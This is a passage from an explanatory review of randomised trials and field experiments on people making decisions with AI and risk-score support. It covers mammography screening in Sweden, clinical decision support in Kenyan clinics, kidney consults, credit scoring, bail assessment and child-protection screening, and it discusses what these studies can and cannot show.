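In all these trials the doctors judged past, written or simulated cases. With such cases, every doctor can judge the same patient, and researchers can plant a mistake in the advice without hurting anybody. Researchers can also avoid selective labels, as in the radiology experiment, where the experts assessed every patient, including those whom a hospital would have sent home without further tests.

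A written case, however, gives the doctor and the model the same facts. This meets one of Meehl's conditions for a fair contest and removes the expert's private information, but it also leaves out the work of finding the facts. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, other clinicians had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen what to include in the summary. GPT-4's 92% measures reasoning from that summary, and the researchers warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

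Experiments can require professionals to gather some of the information themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors interviewed a patient simulated by GPT-4o by voice. The simulated patient answered only what they asked and did not volunteer a diagnosis. If a doctor forgot to ask about a recent trip, neither the doctor nor the AI aid listening in could take it into account.

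The first diagnosis trial excluded simple cases with few plausible diagnoses, as well as extremely rare ones. This makes differences between groups easier to detect, but doctors ordinarily see many simple cases in which a model has little to add.

Suppose an aid raises the share of sick patients doctors identify from 80% to 90%, and the share of healthy patients they wrongly identify as sick from 5% to 10%. In a test with 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, doctors with the aid find ten more sick patients and raise five more false alarms, so they get more cases right. In a clinic where 100 of 10,000 patients are sick, they also find ten more, but they raise 495 more false alarms. Whether the aid is worth using there depends on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

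People may also decide differently when nothing is at stake. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the radiologists in their experiment were not just being careless. They offered a random subset a chance to win a $120 bonus, with better odds for greater accuracy, and the offer made no significant difference to the results. Their participants also performed about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. But a bonus for accuracy does not reproduce the fear of blame or a lawsuit.

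Most experiments are also too short for people to learn how far to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the studies were not told whether their answers were right. Synergy was somewhat higher in the studies where they were told, but the evidence is tentative. A radiologist who works with the same program for a year may learn where it fails if she hears what happened to her patients. The Swedish MASAI trial, which tested AI on real mammograms under a different arrangement, had more favourable results than the chest X-ray experiment.

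Lending and bail decisions are harder to turn into test cases because of selective labels. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, or how a defendant jailed until trial would have behaved if released. The five Mount Sinai radiologists who agreed on what an X-ray showed were judging a condition that the patient already had. Experienced lenders who agreed on whether a refused applicant had looked like a good risk would be making a forecast, and if the loan officers in the experiment disagreed with it, no repayment record would show who was right.

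An experiment on lending would also need to include the facts that officers normally collect themselves. If the file mentioned the roadworks, every participant would know about them, and the experiment would measure how well officers use such a fact once they have it. If the file left them out, officers could not discover them by visiting the street, and the experiment would underestimate what officers can add to the model.

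## Randomised trials in medical practice

In working clinics, researchers can randomly assign patients or their clinicians to care with AI or to usual care, then compare the patients' outcomes. The three main trials described here had no group in which the AI decided alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, half to this double reading and half to AI-supported reading, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

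In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI therefore never cleared a woman by itself. Because the trial tested delegation and assistance together, its results cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would have required one group with only the sorting and another with only the marks.

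About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Double reading for 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. If 900 women have one reader and 100 have two, the total is 1,100, which is 45% fewer. The measured reduction was 44%.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. This was a 29% increase, without a significant rise in false alarms. Among the first 80,033 women, the figures had been 6.1 and 5.1, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference could still have been due to chance.

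#### What "non-inferior" means

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main measure. Screening misses these cancers, and doctors diagnose them before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after a clear mammogram, and others were already visible but the readers missed them.

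*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but with so few cancers the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 1.18, which means anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

The researchers decided in advance to call the AI arrangement "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, with an upper confidence limit of 1.18 against a threshold of 1.20. The arrangement is probably not much worse than double reading, by the standard the researchers chose, but the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. A health service that considered a 10% increase unacceptable would still be unsure whether the arrangement was acceptable.

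Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

#### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman then has surgery or other treatment she did not need. MASAI's figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Double reading would have found some of the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 at a later screening, and others may never have caused symptoms.

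The higher sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers would have caused harm, because harmless cancers also count towards it. If the AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76)).

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers point to a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. This is reassuring, although some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to do harm. Longer follow-up would help show whether the AI merely found cancers earlier, in which case the total in the other group should catch up over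 later screening rounds, or led to overdiagnosis, which would leave a lasting gap.

#### Other countries and the missing AI-only group

The trial tested one AI product in one country, Sweden. Women there are invited to screening every 18 to 24 months, or annually if their risk is higher, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In a country that screens less often, interval cancers would have more time to appear. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI cannot save a second reading. In Korea, which has such a programme, a non-randomised study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI help and 5.01 without. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that the gains depend on the AI tool and on how a clinic builds it into screening.

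Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some idea of what an AI-only group might have shown. It compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists in MASAI may therefore have added little to detection, though they may still have prevented many false alarms.

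MASAI may have had better results than the chest X-ray experiment because the sorting did not depend on how well radiologists weighed the AI's score. The marks also showed radiologists where to look, and they could then examine the spot themselves. But the two studies also differed in the AI and the task, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. An officer may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

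Penda's first language-model assistant gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Its replacement, AI Consult, checks every visit. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays one of three signals:

- Green means that the model found no problem.
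- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues, although she can leave her decision unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the note checks right. It first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

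Michigan Public describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The model issued a yellow alert to check his heart because his notes recorded a high heart rate. The check still required a physical examination, in which Njeri heard a sign of a heart defect through her stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed the defect.

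#### The 2025 study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. The software ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians had access to the tool. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates compared with other people's. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without.

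108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (about 29 visits in 100 instead of 35), and treatment errors were 13% less common (about 50 in 100 instead of 57). In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% less common, which could be chance.

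Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, but not among the others. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear.

However, the doctors rated the visits from notes alone. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of them may have described the same care more fully. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only slightly more often than they would by chance. The median visit also lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes).

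Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the gap, and only about 40% of patients had answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

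OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees were also among the researchers. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which reduced the risk of bias in individual ratings, but OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in how the study presented the results.

#### The later trial

A trial more independent of OpenAI began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

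The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit or harm from a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI tool. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted and unadjusted results can both be right because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

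Suppose that treatment fails for 40 in 1,000 patients at clinic A and 10 in 1,000 at clinic B, and that AI lowers these rates to 30 and 8. If the AI group has 3,000 patients from clinic A and 1,000 from clinic B, it will have 98 failures. If the group without AI has 1,000 from A and 3,000 from B, it will have 70. The AI helps at both clinics but looks harmful if we compare only the totals.

The adjusted result could still be due to chance. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

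Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult, and more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the researchers found no clear improvement in several kinds of care, including antibiotics for fever, malaria treatment and the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel judged their response justified in only 28% of cases. By that standard, automation neglect was much more common than automation bias. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that the panel could not see in the notes. One had complained in the earlier study that the tool flagged injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

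Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use AI Consult, unlike Penda in the earlier study. Some clinicians in their comparison group may have used it until the week before and kept what they had learned. Both would reduce the difference between the groups.

Even a useful tool might have failed this test. Suppose treatment fails for 20 in 1,000 patients and clinicians' mistakes cause eight of those failures. If the tool flags six of the eight and clinicians correct half of these, they prevent three failures. That is a 15% reduction, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction, from 20 to 10. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

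### Kidney specialists who came unasked

In a trial at the University of Chicago, AI greatly increased the amount of advice doctors received, but their patients did no better. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes how researchers randomly assigned 180 hospital patients to two groups between 2019 and 2024. A machine-learning score had identified all of them as at risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In one group, the score automatically triggered a visit from a kidney specialist, who examined the patient and left advice for the doctors in charge. In the other, a specialist came only if those doctors asked.

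Specialists made 121 visits and 270 recommendations in the group with automatic visits, compared with 19 visits and 36 recommendations in the other group. Yet 42% of the patients with automatic visits developed kidney injury, compared with 36% of the others. Chance could easily produce this difference in such a small trial. The researchers also found no significant effect on the length of hospital stays or on deaths.

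The doctors in charge were free to ignore the advice, and often did. They fully followed 68% of the recommendations about medicines and fluids when they had requested the visit themselves, but only 41% when the score had triggered it. A doctor who asks for a specialist usually has a question in mind, whereas the automatic visits produced advice on problems the doctor might not have considered important. The most common recommendation was a change of diet. The researchers suggested that doctors may struggle to pick out the urgent advice because so many hospital patients have some risk to their kidneys.

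The advice may also have been ineffective, since it is unclear whether stopping a drug that can damage the kidneys helps before blood tests show any injury. The researchers could have learned more by also testing the advice with doctors who had agreed to follow it.

In other trials, AI has had almost no effect on treatment. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on a risk score for emergency patients that was at least as accurate as the clinicians' intuition but changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients.

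### Comparing the three trials

| | MASAI | Later Penda trial | Chicago kidney trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What clinicians did differently | Read most mammograms once instead of twice, with suspicious areas marked | Revised some notes and plans after alerts | Specialists visited more patients and gave more advice |
| Who saw which cases | The score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram | Clinicians saw their own patients as usual | The score sent specialists to patients at risk, but other doctors stayed in charge |
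| Patient outcome | Interval cancers: not much worse, possibly better | Treatment failure: no clear difference | Kidney injury: no clear difference |

In MASAI, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each image, so the system saved work whether or not they agreed with it. At Penda, the tool could help patients only if clinicians changed a plan they had already made and the new plan was of benefit. In Chicago, the score was used to direct specialists to particular patients, much as in MASAI, but those specialists could only advise, whereas MASAI's radiologists could recall a woman themselves.

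The results for patients in Sweden and Kenya are more alike than their headlines suggest. In Sweden, the estimated ratio for interval cancers was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. In Kenya, the estimated ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a range of 0.55 to 1.08 (this is a ratio of odds, which is almost the same thing for rare events). Neither trial proved that AI improved the outcome. The Swedish researchers tested whether AI was much worse and found that it was not, while the Kenyan researchers tested whether it was better and got an inconclusive result. AI Consult would also have passed the Swedish test, but the Kenyan researchers had not set a limit in advance on how much worse it could be, as a fair test requires.

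MASAI's result is still the more useful of the two, because "not much worse" is a good result when the arrangement also reduces the reading by 44%. AI Consult did not save clinicians time in either study, but it cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so even a small health benefit might justify it.

Clinicians can also undermine a trial by changing who receives the AI's help. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark tested a display of patients' changing risk on an 85-bed heart ward at an American teaching hospital. They randomly assigned 10,422 hospital stays to beds with or without the display, and let staff decide how to respond. Patients' outcomes did not improve. But staff had moved 11% of the patients into or out of the beds with the display, and tended to move sicker patients to beds with it. The researchers dropped patients from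 the analysis once they moved, so the groups they compared were no longer purely random.

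## Randomised trials in lending and public services

None of the medical trials had a group in which the model decided alone. Lending trials can come closer to having one, because many lenders already follow a model's recommendation by default. Researchers can give some of these lenders more freedom to change the recommendation and see whether their loans perform better.

### Letting lenders adjust a credit score

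*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit, as when a flour mill delivers to a bakery and lets it pay a month later. The companies all used Credit2B, a platform that pools payment records, financial statements and other data on nearly 500,000 customers. A neural network, a kind of machine-learning model, predicts whether each customer will pay late, and the platform turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

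The researchers randomly gave half of the lenders a slider that started at the recommended limit and that they could move up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other lenders could still depart from the recommendation, so the trial compares more discretion with less. The gap between what lenders lent and what the platform recommended grew 18% more among lenders with the slider.

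They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Suppose the mill gives two bakeries $10,000 of credit each, and one always pays on time while the other always pays late. If the mill moves $2,000 of credit from the late payer to the reliable one, the late payer's share of the credit falls from 50% to 40%, even though neither bakery has changed its habits.

Lenders with the slider had customers who later paid better and had better credit scores. The payment records are the stronger evidence, because a credit score is itself a prediction. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque customers, private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms that used social media, the two groups of lenders did about equally well. Economists had assumed that small private firms in general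 benefit from a lender who knows them. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now get some of that knowledge from other sources, so the lender's judgement matters less.

Discretion increased credit risk among customers whom several lenders were competing for, but those lenders also gained more sales orders. A mill may be sensible to offer a financially weak bakery generous terms to win its business from a rival, even if the decision looks like a mistake when judged only by late payments. The model predicts only late payments, so a lender with wider aims will sometimes have good reason to override it even without private information.

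The trial was too short to show how the loans would have performed over several years. Trade credit also differs from bank lending because the lender also profits from the sale. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

### Credit committees waiting for a score

People made the lending decisions at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses, and the model was new. Loan officers collected most of the information themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the occupied tables at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer then took the application to a committee that included the branch manager and one or two colleagues.

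The committee could approve the application, reject it, refer it to a regional manager, or send the officer out for more information. The last two options left the decision unmade and cost the bank money. In an early version of their study, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) report that regional managers earned at least four times an officer's basic wage. Committee members' bonuses depended on the loans their branch issued, whoever had approved them, so they lost little by leaving a hard decision to someone else.

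For the later version, Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, the researchers analysed a four-month pilot in eight branches. They randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures:

- The committee decided as usual, without a score.
- It saw a credit score while it discussed the application.
- It made an interim decision first, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards and that it could then change its mind.

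When committees had a score, they spent more time per application, with most of the extra time going to difficult ones, and left more than 40% fewer applications undecided. They also reached more decisions when they had to wait for the score, and 75% of that increase came before they saw it. They almost never changed an interim decision after seeing the score.

Suppose committees normally leave 20 of 100 applications undecided, and that under the waiting procedure they leave 12. They would have settled six of the additional eight before seeing the score, when they had the same information as a committee with no score. Most of the effect therefore came from expecting a score. The bank calculated the score from facts already in the application file, so even when the committee saw it, they learned little that they could not have worked out themselves.

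Paravisini and Schoar suggest that people work harder while waiting for a score because the score will make it easier for others to check what the officer knows. An officer who has been too cautious, or too friendly with a borrower, can expect the branch manager to notice when the score appears. The bank did not tie pay to the score, so any pressure must have come from something like concern for one's reputation, but the trial could not identify the exact cause. An interim decision may also be easier to make because the committee can revise it, which could account for some of the gain.

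This result seems to contradict the earlier evidence that good predictions make people try less hard. The difference may be due to who else sees the prediction. A fact-checker working alone gains little by finding an answer that GPT-4o already has, but the loan officer sits next to her manager, who sees the prediction too.

Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar branches outside the pilot. Defaults fell and loans became more profitable, which suggests that committees kept using soft information alongside the score. The number of loans did not change, because regional managers had previously decided the cases that committees now decided themselves. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one, because the two groups of branches may have differed in other ways.

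A bank that judged the score by how often it changed a committee's decision would have concluded that the score was useless. Judging a score by how often people override it has the same problem.

### Showing loan evaluators the model's reasons

Some lenders show staff the factors behind an algorithm's recommendation, hoping to improve overrides. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested this idea in a field experiment on loan evaluation. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons, giving four combinations. The editors who published the study report in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* that evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone in all four. Most experiments do not find this kind of synergy.

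In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases in which to do so. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant increase in loans to people who later defaulted.

Evaluators improved mainly by spotting contradictions between the algorithm's recommendation and the factors listed for it. An algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a long record of punctual repayment among its main factors. Such a mismatch helps the evaluator decide what to check, though it does not prove that the recommendation is wrong. The algorithm was already very accurate, and evaluators made the results worse when they disagreed with it too often.

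Overrides can improve without becoming more frequent, as an invented example shows. Evaluators handle 1,000 applications and override the algorithm in 50 of them (5%), with or without the reasons. Without the reasons, 25 overrides correct a mistake and 25 spoil a correct decision, so there is no net gain in correct decisions. With the reasons, 35 correct a mistake and 15 spoil a correct decision, so the evaluators get 20 more applications right than the algorithm would have alone.

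A related experiment at a large Asian microloan company suggests that evaluators need other information to check a machine's explanations against. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators improved significantly when they had both the explanations and extensive information about the applicant. If a loan officer knows only a bakery's sales figures, an explanation that cites low sales will not help.

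A lender that repeated either test would face the problem of selective labels. It could get round this by approving some applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

### The Public Safety Assessment before one judge

Bail decisions have the same problem, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, partly avoided it by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age, charge and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that showing the judge the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

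The assessment could have improved decisions in individual cases even if it had little effect on decisions overall. In a follow-up, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the accuracy of the judge alone, the judge with the assessment and the assessment alone.

The method can compare the judge's mistakes in the two groups without knowing what any particular person on bail would have done if released without it. It relies on random assignment to make the groups alike. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 700 in each without cash bail. Of those released, 140 miss court or commit a crime in the group without the assessment, and 120 do in the group with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would do so if released without bail. If the judge released 20 fewer of them in the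 group with the assessment, the judge must have imposed bail on 20 more of them. Since the number of people on bail is the same in both groups, the judge also imposed bail on 20 fewer people who did not need it, and total mistakes fell by 40.

This reasoning works for the judge's decisions with and without the assessment, but no case was decided by the assessment alone. Following the assessment would have meant releasing some people on whom the judge imposed bail, so the researchers could only work out a range of possible results for them.

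In this courtroom trial, the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, and replacing the judge with the assessment would have made them less accurate. The trial showed no clear augmentation, and so no evidence of synergy. The assessment may have added little because it relies on a few facts that a judge can read in the file within minutes.

Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial covered a single judge. Their own trial, in child protection, involved about 170 workers and had a more favourable result.

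### A risk score for child-protection teams

The trial took place in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They had a few minutes for each family, and the county investigated about 30% of the children.

The tool came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, whose researchers had developed a similar tool for Allegheny County. Like the current version of that tool, it used a family's records to predict removal from home within two years, on a scale of 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The score did not take the new allegation into account. Unlike in Allegheny County, no score triggered a default decision, and teams did not have to look at the score. According to their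 notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills randomised access to the tool by household, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial included 4,681 children. To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first decision. The table gives their results for six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment.

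| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 11% |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 34% |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 6% |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 59% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 14% |

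Injury admissions thus fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills had reported a 29% fall in a January 2025 version, but the latest version replaces that figure. None of the six results is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all are in the same direction. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a change this large about 5% of the time. For comparison, children the county removed from home scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children.

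The researchers listed the hospital outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry in September 2022, before they received the records, which limited their freedom to pick whichever outcomes looked best. But they did not specify how to combine the outcomes, and the result is weaker with some other methods. A simple count of hospital visits with any of the six features fell by 13%, a drop that would occur by chance 10% of the time.

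The largest effect was on the worst-off children. The share in the top 1% of the harm index fell by 60%, or about 20 children, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. If the tool protected 20 children from maltreatment, the researchers estimate that it saved the public at least $1.25m, against a cost of about $280,000 over two years.

#### Who the teams investigated

In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that teams with the tool seemed to have become slightly less likely to investigate families with high scores. They have since withdrawn this finding, which they traced to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings. The notes show that workers never opened the tool in those meetings, so it cannot have caused the difference, and the evidence for the difference had been weak anyway. Without these children, the tool made almost no difference to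 how often teams investigated families at each score.

The corrected result is still surprising because the score predicted later harm well, yet teams investigated families with high scores about as often as those with low scores, with or without the tool. This is partly for legal reasons. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a complaint that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect should not lead to one, however long the family's record. Many high-scoring families also already had a caseworker, and in the previous year the county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

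The score measures how likely a child is to be removed, not how much an investigation would help. A family with a score of 20 may gain little from another investigator if a caseworker already visits every week, while a family with a score of 6 may gain a lot if a violent partner has just moved in and the tool has no information about him.

Children's health seems to have improved because the teams chose better among families with similar scores, since the county investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. Suppose that 100 children have a score of 18, that 20 of them are in serious danger, and that the team investigates 30. If the team reaches six of the 20 without the tool and 12 with it, the investigation rate stays at 30%, but the number of endangered children whom nobody visits falls from 14 to eight.

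Grimon and Mills found that, among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with the tool later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations. Since the two groups started out alike and the county had not intervened with these children, the difference suggests that teams with the tool were better at judging whom they could safely leave alone. Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6% in the other group.

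It is less clear how a score based on old records helped with this. Workers, like the judge in Wisconsin, could already look up nearly all the information behind the score. The tool condensed hundreds of items scattered through a family's history, which left teams more time for the new allegation. In their notes, teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used more words that compare the present with the past, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's history.

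It may also have helped that workers knew what the tool left out. In demand-forecasting experiments summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to take a fixed average of their own forecast and an algorithm's, even when they have important information that the algorithm lacks. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used made them better at judging when to depart from it.

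#### The tool alone

State law did not let the tool decide by itself, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They ran the simulation on the group without the tool, where they knew what had happened to each child after the team's decision.

If the team and the rule agreed about a child, the researchers used the actual outcome. If the team had investigated but the rule would not have recommended it, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without the investigation, which favours the rule. If the rule would have recommended an investigation but the team had not done one, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the child's later harm and tried a range of values for that benefit.

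Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated rule under any plausible assumption about the benefit of an investigation. The difference was within the margin of error, so the researchers' claim that people and the tool together outperformed either alone goes further than this evidence. The trial is better evidence for augmentation, in which people do better with the tool than without it, than for synergy, in which they also outperform the tool alone.

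Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own, with no sign that this would have protected them better. The tool seems to have reduced a different disparity. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the tool nearly eliminated this gap. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers define race.

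#### A second trial

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child welfare referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received the usual records for every referral and a risk score for a randomly chosen subset. When supervisors had the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

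Later reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits. A child who moves to a foster home has different neighbours and perhaps a different school, so the number of reports could change even if the child is no safer. In Colorado, hospital visits fell without a clear change in repeat reports. Still, outcomes improved in both trials, although only the Northampton County supervisors' decisions moved closer to the scores.

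### Agreement with the model as a measure of success

Managers often check whether staff follow a model, because agreement is easy to count and available immediately. In Colorado, this check would have misled them. A team that investigates 30% of families at every score will agree with the rule "investigate the top 30%" in 58% of cases, because both will investigate 9% of families (30% of 30%) and neither will investigate 49% (70% of 70%). The tool hardly changed how often teams investigated at each score, so agreement would have stayed at about 58%. A manager might have concluded that workers were ignoring the tool and cancelled it, even though children were probably being hurt less often because of it.

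The manager might instead have ordered workers to follow the score more closely. To test this option, Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had not investigated. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, so a rule requiring an investigation at that score might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1 standard deviations. Teams had already found most of the children the rule would have caught, and the extra investigations would have taken workers away from other families.

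Careful checking and simple copying can both produce high agreement with an algorithm, so the agreement rate alone does not show which occurred. High agreement can also accompany better decisions, as it apparently did in Northampton County.

A better test is to withhold the model from a random group of cases and compare what happens to people in both groups, including those for whom staff took no action. The Colorado researchers could make this comparison because hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not the county has investigated.

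## Records from lenders and hospitals

Few lenders or hospitals withhold a model from a random group of cases, so researchers mostly rely on their routine records. A lender's files show who approved each loan, on what terms, and how the borrower repaid. Such records can cover more cases and longer periods than most trials, and they describe staff who work for real pay and have targets to meet.

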